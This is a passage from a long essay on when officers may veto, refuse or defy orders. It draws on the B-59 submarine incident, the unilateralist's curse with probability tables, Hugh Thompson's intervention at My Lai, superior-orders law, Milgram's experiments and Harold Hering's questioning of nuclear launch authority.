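In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov says that after about four hours of this, the Americans dropped something stronger. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, became furious and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have started, and that "we will die, but we will sink them all". Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a vote or a refusal, or say what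 either man advised.

Arkhipov's speech focuses on what happened after B-59 surfaced. The submarine came up among an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers, and American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised platform from which officers command a surfaced submarine. One aircraft switched on its searchlights and opened fire. The light blinded the men on the tower, so the captain could not give any orders. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat. Arkhipov said that if the captain had not been blinded for those seconds, he might have instinctively ordered a dive, and once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at them or around them.

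Arkhipov said nothing about a vote or his own part, and the word "nuclear" came up only in the headline of a 1995 newspaper article he mentioned. The article drew on interviews with Orlov, and Arkhipov considered it a slander on the Soviet armed forces. His silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a version that combines the two accounts. In the National Security Archive's (2022) report of it, Savitsky took the aircraft's fire for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. He could not get down quickly because a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not on B-59, so he must have heard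 this from somebody else.

The torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, and the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, also left recollections. Peace News summarises how the historian Serhii Plokhy used them in his book *Nuclear Folly*. Both men say that Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind. Leonenko also describes the second scare, on the surface, but in his version Savitsky did reach the control room and ordered the torpedo prepared against the destroyer Cony. The signals officer, climbing down behind him, was the one who got stuck. Arkhipov was therefore still on the tower when the Cony flashed an apology for the aircraft's behaviour, and he shouted down to stop. Gary Slaughter, the American sailor who sent the message, remembered it too. In the Peace News account, the episode ends with the crew closing the torpedo tube doors, which would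 mean that the order had got further than Ketov thought.

The available documents do little to establish what happened on B-59. The American destroyers' logs record the practice charges and the surfacing, but the Soviet commanders' report, drafted that December, does not mention any incident on the submarine. The National Security Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, and the brigade certainly had a motive if one of its captains had nearly fired a nuclear weapon without orders. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko says he had hoped that files Russia declassified in 2022 would settle the matter. They contained nothing about it, but he accepts that this doesn't prove anything either way.

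Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at least once. Three men who served under him say so, though they were recalling it decades later and may have influenced one another. Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. There is much weaker evidence that the officers voted, that Arkhipov stood alone against two others, or that the torpedo was moments from launch. Sherwin writes that in every version B-59 would have fired if Arkhipov had not intervened, but in Orlov's version Savitsky regains control of himself before asking for advice. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compares nine published accounts, finds many contradictions, and concludes that nobody involved deserves to be called the man who saved the world. He also denies that luck decided the outcome, whereas Sherwin and Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, both attribute it mostly to luck.

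They also disagree about how close the world came to war. Sherwin thinks firing the torpedo would have guaranteed a nuclear response. Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, endorses another historian's judgement that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". Both could be right, because Sherwin is describing what would have followed a launch, while the judgement Radchenko endorses also takes in how likely an angry order was to lead to one.

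### Whose consent a launch needed

The usual explanation of the three-man vote is that a Soviet captain needed the political officer's agreement to fire a nuclear torpedo, and that because the brigade's chief of staff was aboard B-59, its captain needed his agreement too. Peace News states this as fact. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes it as a "private compact" among the three officers, and adds that they were meant to check with Moscow first. Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions any such rule. According to the National Security Archive, the captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. The written instructions that Arkhipov quoted covered conventional weapons, which a captain could use on orders from the head of the navy or if his submarine came under attack.

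If the launch did need Arkhipov's consent, he followed procedure when he withheld it. A rule that three people must agree leaves each of them free to refuse, and refusing is no more disobedient than a juror's vote to acquit. Raz's exclusionary reasons do not apply, because a consent rule exists to obtain each officer's own view, and an officer who agrees only because the captain wants him to defeats that purpose. An officer who refuses out of spite or carelessness can still act wrongly, but he does not disobey.

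If no such rule existed, Arkhipov was a senior officer who objected, and the captain listened. As far as we know, Arkhipov didn't break procedure or disobey orders in that case either. We don't know what he would have done if Savitsky, the captain, had insisted.

Savitsky came closer to a departure than Arkhipov did. Nobody had holed B-59, and Moscow had not ordered him to fire. If the spoken instructions were as the Archive reports them, firing would have broken them, and Arkhipov was holding his captain to procedure. (Whether an officer may refuse a launch order that does come from the top, because it may be unlawful, is the question that Harold Hering's case raises.)

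### Three officers and a mistaken war

There is a good argument for requiring several people's consent, whatever the rule on B-59 was. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best, any one of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates how good the step would be, with some random error. If the step is harmful, it takes only one person who overestimates it badly enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not, but his release was enough to ruin large areas of farmland.

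If each of N people wrongly decides to act with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose no war has begun, but each of three officers on a submarine independently has a 0.3 probability of wrongly concluding that one has. If any one of them can launch, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three must agree, it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But requiring agreement also makes a launch less likely when the war is real. If each officer then recognises it with probability 0.7, all three do so only 0.7³ of the time, or about 34%.

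| Who can launch | Chance of launch if there is no war | Chance of launch if war is real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer | 65.7% | 97.3% |
| The captain alone | 30% | 70% |
| Any two of the three | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| All three together | 2.7% | 34.3% |

A majority rule is better than leaving the decision to the captain, whether or not there is a war. Choosing between majority and unanimity is harder, because unanimity prevents about 19 more mistaken launches in every 100 cases without a war, but also prevents about 44 more correct ones in every 100 cases with a war. If war and peace are equally likely, unanimity is better when a mistaken launch is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a missed one. The situation on B-59 easily met that condition, because a mistaken launch might have started a war, whereas a missed one would have spared some American ships in a war already under way.

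Requiring unanimity on each boat would still have left the whole operation unsafe. Four submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. If all four crews had gone through the same ordeal, and each had a 2.7% chance of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would have been about 10%.

These figures assume that the officers' errors are independent, and on B-59 they can't have been. All three men heard the same explosions, breathed the same air and had the same lack of news. Suppose that on one such night in five the explosions are so convincing that all three officers conclude that war has begun, and that on the other nights each errs independently with probability 0.125. Each officer is still wrong 30% of the time, as before. But the chance that all three are wrong together rises from 2.7% to about 20%, so unanimity offers far less protection than it seems to. (The chance that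 at least one is wrong falls, from 66% to 46%.)

Fear and rank make this worse. A captain who screams that the war has started makes it harder for the others to disagree without giving them any new evidence. If the political officer then agrees out of deference, his consent adds no independent judgment. Officers can reduce the problem by sharing what they have seen and heard before anyone announces a conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues recommend pooling information as a first defence against the curse. It also helps if the people who must consent can see different things. In the accounts set on the conning tower, Arkhipov was useful because he could see the Americans' signals when Savitsky could not.

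### Lone launches and lone vetoes

Anyone thinking of departing from procedure should therefore ask how many others could do the same, and why they haven't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way to correct for the curse without consulting anyone. The person assumes that her estimate is the most favourable in the group, and acts only if the step still looks worthwhile. If someone else had a higher estimate, that person would act without her. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever she estimates the benefit to be above zero. With two people who could act, each should do so only if her estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1, which is as large as the typical error. More generally, they propose a principle of conformity, under which each person becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting.

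The curse also applies to vetoes. When any member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group blocks steps too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Armstrong (2016) infers in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that each person who can block a step should raise her estimate of its benefit.

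This complicates the case for admiring Arkhipov as the popular story portrays him. Suppose that his two colleagues believed war had begun and he did not, and that each of the three independently had a 70% chance of being right. The chance of that split is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 14.7%, if there is a war, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 6.3%, if there is not. The split is therefore 7/3 times as likely if there is a war. If Arkhipov had put the chance of war at 10% before anyone spoke, he should have raised it to about 21% after taking all three opinions into account.

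He could still have been right to refuse. A 21% chance of war does not justify firing if a mistaken launch would be much more harmful than failing to fire during a real war. His colleagues' opinions were also probably not independent. If the same explosion had frightened them both, their two votes count as one, which his own vote cancels, and the chance of war stays at 10%. But if he had thought beforehand that the chance of war was 50%, two independent colleagues should have raised his estimate to 70%, and he would have needed a much better reason to overrule them.

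One objection to the principle of conformity is that much of what people now admire began with somebody who ignored everyone else. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this argument, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that lone successes may be easier to remember than lone failures. That applies especially to military cases. Historians write about Arkhipov because there was no war, and an officer who blocked a justified order and lost his ship would have few admirers and perhaps no surviving witnesses.

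### Whether a mistaken veto can be put right

A lone veto can be defended because other people can usually correct it, whereas nobody can call back a torpedo. If Arkhipov had been wrong, Savitsky could have asked him again ten minutes later, with the torpedo still on board and perhaps some word from Moscow. Similarly, Armstrong argues that a chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the danger. No such tests follow a nuclear launch. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, since societies seldom get to practise dealing with them. The curse therefore counts much more heavily against an officer who would launch alone than against one who would refuse alone.

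Letting a captain ask again makes a mistaken launch more likely, though. If all three officers judge the situation afresh each time, asking twice raises the chance of a correct launch from 34% to 57%, and the chance of a mistaken one from 2.7% to about 5%. With ten requests, the chance of a mistaken launch is 24%. A veto that a superior can reopen as often as he likes protects much less than one that stands until somebody has new evidence.

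Sometimes there is also no time to correct a mistaken veto. If war had actually begun, the destroyers might have sunk B-59 before its officers could discuss the decision again. Surfacing to wait was also dangerous. It gave the crew air and a chance to recharge the batteries, but it exposed them to the aircraft's guns and, in Leonenko's account, led to a second order to prepare the torpedo.

A secret veto can be as final as a launch, as Arkhipov's might have been if he had pretended to agree and then quietly disabled the torpedo. Unnoticed vetoes would also harm a navy that relies on its weapons to deter an enemy. If ten people had to consent to a launch, and each independently had a 70% chance of recognising a real war, they would all agree less than 3% of the time, and an enemy who knew this would have less to fear.

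Refusing an order can also be the irreversible choice. If a dam operator refuses an order to open the gates and the dam fails as a result, the damage cannot be reversed. Her refusal needs as strong a justification as launching the torpedo would have, because the dam may fail before she can reach the chief engineer for a decision.

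## Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, during the Vietnam War, American infantry were killing the inhabitants of My Lai, a hamlet in the village of Son My. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed near a group of villagers to protect them from approaching soldiers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the villagers. He physically intervened, whereas Petrov gave his superiors an opinion and Arkhipov probably calmed his captain. Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, and policing the infantry was not part of his job, so his case concerns a possible duty to stop other people committing a crime, which is separate from the duty not to take part in one.

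### A scout over the hamlet

Thompson, a 24-year-old warrant officer, flew a small scout helicopter with a crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, and a door gunner, Lawrence Colburn. In *Hugh Thompson*, his own account of the day, Thompson says his job was to fly ahead of the infantry, draw fire and tell them where the enemy was, while two gunships covered him.

The commanders wrongly expected to fight a Viet Cong battalion and wrongly thought that most civilians would have left for market. The army's later inquiry, reproduced in Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, found no real evidence that the company sent into My Lai came under fire. The company killed at least 175 to 200 people there, nearly all women, children and old men. Army criminal investigators estimated that 347 of the hamlet's residents died, and the Zinn Education Project's *Mỹ Lai Massacre and Hugh Thompson* puts the toll of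 the whole massacre at 347 to 504.

Thompson's crew saw only one armed man all day, but they saw bodies everywhere, many of them small children. Some people were still moving in a ditch east of the hamlet, where Lieutenant William Calley's platoon had shot dozens of villagers. Thompson landed and asked a sergeant to help them. The sergeant answered that the only way he could help was to kill them, which Thompson took for a joke. As the helicopter left, Andreotta saw a sergeant firing into the ditch.

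Thompson also marked wounded civilians with smoke and radioed for medical help. His radio reached only the lower gunship, whose crew relayed his messages through the higher one to the ground commanders. This request reached them as a report of eight or nine enemy bodies with equipment. Captain Ernest Medina, the company commander, walked over to collect the equipment and shot a woman while Thompson's crew watched.

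Andreotta then spotted children in a bunker and American soldiers approaching it. Thompson landed again. Colburn testified that Thompson told the crew to fire back if the Americans shot at the villagers while he was getting them out. A lieutenant told Thompson the only way to get them out was with a hand grenade. Thompson told him to keep his men where they were, walked to the bunker and beckoned. The inquiry concluded that 12 to 16 people came out, though Thompson remembered nine or ten. They would not fit in his helicopter, so he persuaded the pilot of the lower gunship to land and fly them to safety in two or three trips. Afterwards the crew went back to the ditch, pulled out a small boy covered in blood and flew him to hospital.

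Retellings make the confrontation more dramatic. In Democracy Now!'s *Hugh Thompson's Crewmember Remembers*, the crew point their guns at the Americans, and in the Zinn Education Project's account they train machine guns on the soldiers. But in the first-person account *Larry Colburn* (2017), the gunner recalls pointing his muzzle at the ground "so there'd be no mistake" and waving to one of the soldiers, who waved back. Many people also believe the lieutenant at the bunker was Calley, whom Thompson picked out of a line-up in 1969, but investigators at the inquiry thought it was probably Lieutenant Brooks of another platoon.

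Back at base, Thompson told his superiors that they could take his wings if this was what the army was doing. His company commander, Major Frederic Watke, went to Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who led the operation, and Barker ordered that there be no unnecessary killing. Medina had received an order to stop the killing about an hour earlier, perhaps because Thompson had seen him shoot the woman. Most of the victims were dead by then, but that afternoon Medina's company rounded up 50 to 75 people in another hamlet and let most of them go.

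The brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, interviewed Thompson two days later. He then reported that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed 20 civilians, and left Thompson out of his written report. The truth came out more than a year later. Clarity Films' *Hugh Thompson* says that many people in the armed forces, the government and the public condemned and shunned Thompson for his part in the investigations and trials. He suffered from post-traumatic stress, alcoholism and nightmares, but stayed in the army until 1983. In 1998 all three crew members received the Soldier's Medal, Andreotta posthumously. It is the army's highest award for bravery not involving direct contact with the enemy.

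### Obeying an illegal order

Calley said he had been following orders. He testified that Medina had told the company to kill every living thing in the hamlet, which Medina denied. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975), the court-martial sentenced him to life, and a general reduced the sentence to twenty years. He served about three, mostly under house arrest.

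The tribunals that tried German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War would have rejected his defence. *Neither Heroes nor Perpetrators* (Ceccaroni, 2026) recounts that the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals rejected obedience as a defence, as did the statutes of the later tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. At most, an order could reduce the sentence.

American military law was more lenient. Calley's trial judge told the jury that any order to kill unresisting people in the army's custody was illegal, but that an illegal order still excuses a soldier unless he knew it was illegal or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances. A majority of the U.S. Court of Military Appeals approved these instructions in *United States v William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), which upheld the conviction. Under the second condition, a soldier can be guilty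 even if he sincerely believed the order was lawful.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is similar. According to Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, an order relieves a person of responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

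For a soldier under American rules, the position is roughly this:

| The order | If he obeys | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | He commits an offence |
| Unlawful, but he does not know it and it is not obvious | The law excuses him | No offence, if a court-martial agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Unlawful, and he knows it or it is obvious | He is guilty of the crime | No offence |

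The middle row shows why the illegality has to be obvious before obedience becomes a crime. A soldier who refuses an order takes a risk, since courts presume it was lawful. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that he had to prove otherwise at his court-martial, and rarely managed to. If he were also guilty whenever he obeyed an order that later turned out to be illegal, he would have to judge its legality himself, possibly under fire, and could be punished for a mistake in either direction. The judges in Calley's appeal quoted an 1867 ruling that also raised the problem of discipline. An army camp would become "a debating school" if every soldier could question the legality of his orders.

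In Raz's terms, the illegality must be clear, no matter how great it is. An order to bomb a supposed barracks that is really a crowded hospital would kill far more people than an order to shoot one baby, but only the order to shoot the baby is obviously wrong to the soldier who receives it.

Critics think the rule excuses too much. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, one camp in the negotiations over Article 33 argued that an order to commit an international crime is always unlawful and so can never excuse anyone. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, commemorated in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), defended this view all his life. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* argues instead that Article 33 matches the traditional law and does not retreat from Nuremberg. The court has hardly tested the question, since it first considered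 the defence in the Al Hassan case and spent three pages on it.

There are two good reasons to side with the critics. First, a soldier who could have learned the truth by asking one question, but didn't, may still escape punishment if the illegality was not obvious. Second, what seems obvious depends on what his superiors have told him, so the more thoroughly an army deceives its soldiers, the more of them can be excused. Calley's lawyers stressed that Medina's briefing had led the company to expect only the enemy in My Lai, and Chief Judge Darden, who dissented, thought the illegality might have been "much less clear" there than in hindsight.

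Darden thought the test was too harsh. He would have convicted only if almost every member of the armed forces would have recognised the illegality immediately, and if the accused should have recognised it given his age, rank, intelligence and training. Judge Quinn answered that the exact wording could not matter when the victims were infants and unarmed civilians. He was surely right about My Lai, since no briefing could lead a soldier to mistake a baby for a combatant. The wording matters in less extreme cases, such as an order to fire on a car that fails to stop at a checkpoint.

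In *Guilty of Obedience*, Ceccaroni (2026) classes the defence of superior orders as an excuse. The killing remains wrong, but the law does not blame a subordinate who could not have known it was criminal. This is easier to accept if whoever gave the order takes the blame instead. That did not happen at My Lai, where Calley was the only person convicted.

### Refusing to shoot and stopping others

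The law on superior orders covers what a soldier does himself. At the ditch, Calley ordered Private James Dursi to shoot, and Dursi refused. Specialist Robert Maples would not hand over his machine gun. Calley and another soldier still killed the people in the ditch, and neither Dursi nor Maples tried to stop them. According to the inquiry, many men in the two companies that killed civilians that day committed no crime, but none of them reported what the others had done.

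The duty not to take part is easier to defend than a duty to intervene. Everyone can fulfil it at the same time, and a person knows when he has done so. A duty to stop others has no clear point at which a person has done enough, and it may require force. If soldiers had to confront one another at gunpoint whenever they suspected a crime, some would misunderstand what they saw and kill innocent comrades.

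That is a good reason for the duty to intervene to fall first on people with authority over the killers, because they can stop the killing with an order. When Medina told one platoon to stop, at about 9.20, it complied promptly and let 50 or 60 villagers leave. Henderson, meanwhile, was flying over the area and had seen some of the bodies. Intervening would have required little of these officers, and it was part of their job in both Collins's sense and the army's. They did far too little, so the question is whether their duty passed to a pilot who had no authority over the infantry.

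### Whether Thompson had to intervene

Most people accept that someone who can save a life must do so if the sacrifice is bearable. Thompson could save about a dozen. He was also the best-placed person to do it, because he had seen the children, he had a helicopter, and the soldiers were only minutes from the bunker. Other aircrew had seen bodies too and could have acted. The fact that they held back gave him little reason to doubt himself, because he had heard what the sergeant at the ditch said and his crew chief had seen what happened next. On B-59, other people's restraint might have been a reason for self-doubt.

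Thompson's earlier actions strengthen the case. By his count, his crew had asked for help three times, and each time soldiers had killed the people the crew was trying to save. This was not his fault, but a person whose well-meant act has exposed others to danger owes them more than a passer-by does. He had also already tried the milder options, and he now knew that calling the infantry for help could get people killed.

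The main reason to call his intervention supererogatory is the danger. Three men in a light helicopter confronted infantry who had been killing people all morning. If each of the three had a 1 in 20 chance of dying, the expected loss was 0.15 lives, against about twelve villagers who would almost certainly have died, a ratio of 80 to 1. Still, morality is usually thought to allow people to decline a serious risk to their own lives, even when accepting it would reduce the expected number of deaths.

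This allowance is smaller for a scout pilot than for most people, because Thompson's job was to make the enemy shoot at him. If the army could ask him to run that risk to find a cache of mortar shells, as he did that same morning, it is hard to see why it couldn't ask him to run a similar risk to save a dozen civilians. But a pilot who draws enemy fire can count on support from his own side, which Thompson could not do at the bunker. If shooting had started, the survivors might have faced a court-martial for killing Americans, and even though no one fired, Thompson suffered for what he did that day for decades.

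Thompson's threat against his own side had to be permissible before it could be heroic. People may ordinarily use force to protect others from murder if it is necessary and proportionate. Thompson's instruction met that standard fairly well, since he told his crew to fire only if the Americans shot at the villagers. It was still risky, because if Colburn had fired, the soldiers would probably have fired back, perhaps killing the crew and the villagers.

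Colburn's position shows a problem with judging orders by how they sound. An order to fire on American troops sounds manifestly unlawful, and most soldiers who heard it without context would refuse it. But it was probably lawful here, and Colburn could tell because he had spent the morning looking at the bodies. This is why the words "under the circumstances" in the instructions at Calley's court-martial matter so much. Thompson was also risking his two crewmen's lives, and it is fitting that the army eventually honoured all three men.

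Both sides of the argument are partly right, because some of what Thompson did that day was riskier than the rest. He was required to radio for help and report the killings. Doing so involved little danger, and standing directives already obliged commanders to pass reports of civilian casualties up the chain. He was probably also required to land at the bunker and plead with the lieutenant, once he knew what was likely to happen otherwise. Thompson went beyond duty, though not by much, when he kept going after the lieutenant mentioned the grenade, with his own crew ready to fire. A pilot who had pleaded and then backed away from armed men would deserve sympathy. Watke deserves much less, because he was convinced that Barker was lying to him about the killings, yet he waited until ten that night to tell his own superior, when doing so sooner would have put him in no physical danger.

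### How often people refuse

The best-known evidence on how often people refuse comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran his experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. A volunteer, called the teacher, read word pairs to a learner and was told to give him an electric shock for each mistake, rising in thirty steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. The experimenter urged any teacher who hesitated to go on. In the most widely cited version, where the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start and later protested about it, 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum.

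Milgram ran 23 versions, and the results varied enormously. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected them, including these:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, silent | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
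| Two other teachers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Another teacher (an actor) gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Across the 21 versions that they could compare, 43.6% of 740 people went all the way, so most people stopped at some point.

The version of Milgram's experiment in which somebody else gave the shocks is the closest to the position of a bystander at My Lai. The participant only read out the words, and just 3 of 40 broke off. Because participants were still taking part, the result does not measure how many people would stop a crime they had nothing to do with. But it suggests that people find it much easier to go along with harm when another person carries it out. Seeing others refuse also matters. In another version, 36 of 40 participants stopped before the end after two other teachers had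 refused.

Having to defy somebody face to face may do more to keep people obedient than the order itself. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reviews a reanalysis of Milgram's results. On average, about 11% of people went to the end in versions where they could stop without an open clash with the experimenter, compared with about 55% where they could not. This might help explain why the man who intervened at My Lai was an outsider. Thompson's unit was based some sixty miles from the infantry's, and he did not have to live with the men he confronted, whereas Dursi had to refuse his own platoon leader.

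Milgram's results are less reliable than their fame suggests. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) argues from archival research that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, then edited his film of the experiment to play down resistance. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real. The psychologist Gina Perry reports in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. Milgram's obedience rate therefore probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But participants who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to say afterwards that they never believed the shocks were real, which could account for some of the difference.

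It is not clear that the obedient participants in Milgram's experiments were obeying. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that many trembled and stuttered, and tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 recorded sessions. Teachers had to follow five steps for each shock, such as reading the question and announcing the voltage. Those who reached 450 volts always pressed the lever, but none followed the whole procedure throughout. On average they broke it in 48.4% of the sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, while people who eventually refused had broken it in 30.6% of theirs. The recordings can't show whether the people who reached 450 volts were panicking, trying to get it over with or no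 longer cared about the memory test.

Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full experiment, so Grzyb and Dolinski's own study, in Poland, stopped at 150 volts. In the standard role, 36 of 40 people went that far, as did 31 of 40 who had first taught the learner the material, a difference that was not statistically significant. Obedience was high even though the researchers had told everyone at least three times that they could leave and keep their payment. Nobody knows how many would have continued to 450 volts.

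Very few such studies involve soldiers. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. In a brain scanner, each participant heard repeated orders to give another person a real shock, and earned five cents for each shock given. The cadets refused somewhat less often than the civilians. In one of the two rounds, 62% of cadets and 75% of civilians refused at least a tenth of the time. In the other, the figures were 66% and 71%. Five civilians, but no cadets, often gave shocks when ordered not to.

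Nobody had refused in the pilot studies, because participants thought that disobeying would spoil the research. So the researchers added a short statement to the instructions saying that nobody had to follow the orders and that the decision was the participant's own. After this change, all 53 cadets refused at least once.

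## Harold Hering and the order to launch nuclear missiles

In 1973 Harold Hering, an American Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could be sure that an order to launch was lawful. Launch officers work underground and receive only a coded message, so they have almost no way to tell a lawful order from a criminal one, whereas Hugh Thompson could see from his helicopter that soldiers were killing unarmed people. The Air Force took Hering off the course and later discharged him, although he had disobeyed no order and had said that he would turn his launch key if ordered to.

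### A question after class

Hering had spent most of his career flying rescue helicopters, and in Vietnam he hovered under fire while his crew winched pilots out of the forest. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), a radio documentary, he says that pilots his age were getting desk jobs and he wanted to stay on the front line, so he trained as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The course covered the safeguards against a rogue crew member, and these satisfied him. When the class discussed a pre-emptive strike, in which the United States would fire first, Hering realised that nobody had mentioned any safeguards on the president who would order it.

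After class, he asked the instructor how he could tell that an order "came from a sane president", in the famous wording that Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* repeats. The instructor asked him to put the question in writing. In his letter, Hering also wrote that he might someday have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order", and he asked how he could be sure that he was taking part in a justifiable act. He said he would turn his key, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be placing blind faith in one man, whose health, personality and politics might all affect the decision.

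A sane president can order a war crime. A lawful strike can still be a terrible idea, or be ordered by a president in the middle of a breakdown. Hering wanted to know whether anyone checked for these problems before a launch order reached him.

About six days before graduation, the Air Force pulled Hering out of training. Superior officers told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no "need to know", the military's test for sharing secret information. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), quotes his reply to the Air Force, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being." According to Radiolab, a military judge offered to tear up the question so that everyone could forget it, but Hering still wanted an answer. When he could not get one, he asked for other duties. The Air Force instead withheld his promotion to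 lieutenant colonel, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He left the Air Force in 1975.

General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Air Force's nuclear forces at the time of the discharge, later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to launch and had reserved the right to judge the order for himself. Hering denied this, and the letter supports him. Even if Dougherty was right, Hering's conditions were a reason to keep him away from missiles, but a poor reason to end the career of an officer with an outstanding record who had asked for other duties.

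Hering became a long-distance lorry driver and later a counsellor for the Salvation Army. He told Rosenbaum that he thought he had acted properly "but felt shame", and that he would ask the question again.

### What a launch crew can check

When a launch order arrives, the two officers on duty decode it separately and compare results. They also check the order's code against one in a sealed envelope. If everything matches, they turn their keys at the same time.

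These steps show that the order is authentic, meaning that it came from someone entitled to send it, but not whether the president was sober, whether he had consulted anyone or whether the enemy had attacked. The crew usually doesn't know what its missiles will hit either.

In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) tried to establish from public documents who stands between the president and the crew. A 1974 directive seemed to put the secretary of defense in the chain of command. But in Air Force doctrine from 2015, the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, to the regional and specialised commands and then to the crews. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, confirmed to Wellerstein and his colleagues that the secretary is not in the chain and that his objection would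 have no legal effect. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said the system was designed to send the order straight from the Pentagon's war room to the crews.

Perry thought the chairman might try to disobey but could face a court-martial. Wellerstein doubts that anyone would refuse a correctly formatted order, partly because the same doctrine calls nuclear use "a political decision and not a military one". He expects someone would find a way around a president who was obviously raving, but he worries more about a rash order from a president who sounds normal. He argues that relying on officers to refuse such an order amounts to hoping that the system will break in a convenient way.

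A single crew's refusal would probably not prevent a launch. Each crew's key turn counts as one "launch vote", and two votes from different crews are enough. In a squadron of American Minuteman missiles, five crews control the same missiles, so the launch fails only if at least four of them refuse. If each crew independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of that is 6 in 32, or about 19%. If each has a 20% chance of refusing, it is less than 1%.

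Missile crews would also have trouble refusing only the unjustified orders, because justified and unjustified orders look the same from underground. Crews that refused half of the unjustified orders would refuse about half of the justified ones too. Following the news might help a little, since an order to launch when there is no crisis is some evidence that something has gone wrong, but an enemy planning a surprise attack would also choose a quiet week.

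With so little to go on, a crew member can realistically decide only whether to obey every authentic order or none. Rosenbaum favours obeying none, because he regards any nuclear launch as genocidal. In a book he dedicated to Hering, he urges anyone with a launch key never to turn it, and Hering told him decades later that he agreed. Someone who holds this view before taking the post should say so and decline it. An officer who takes the post while secretly intending never to fire misleads everyone above him about what would happen if they ordered a launch.

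### When a nuclear order would be illegal

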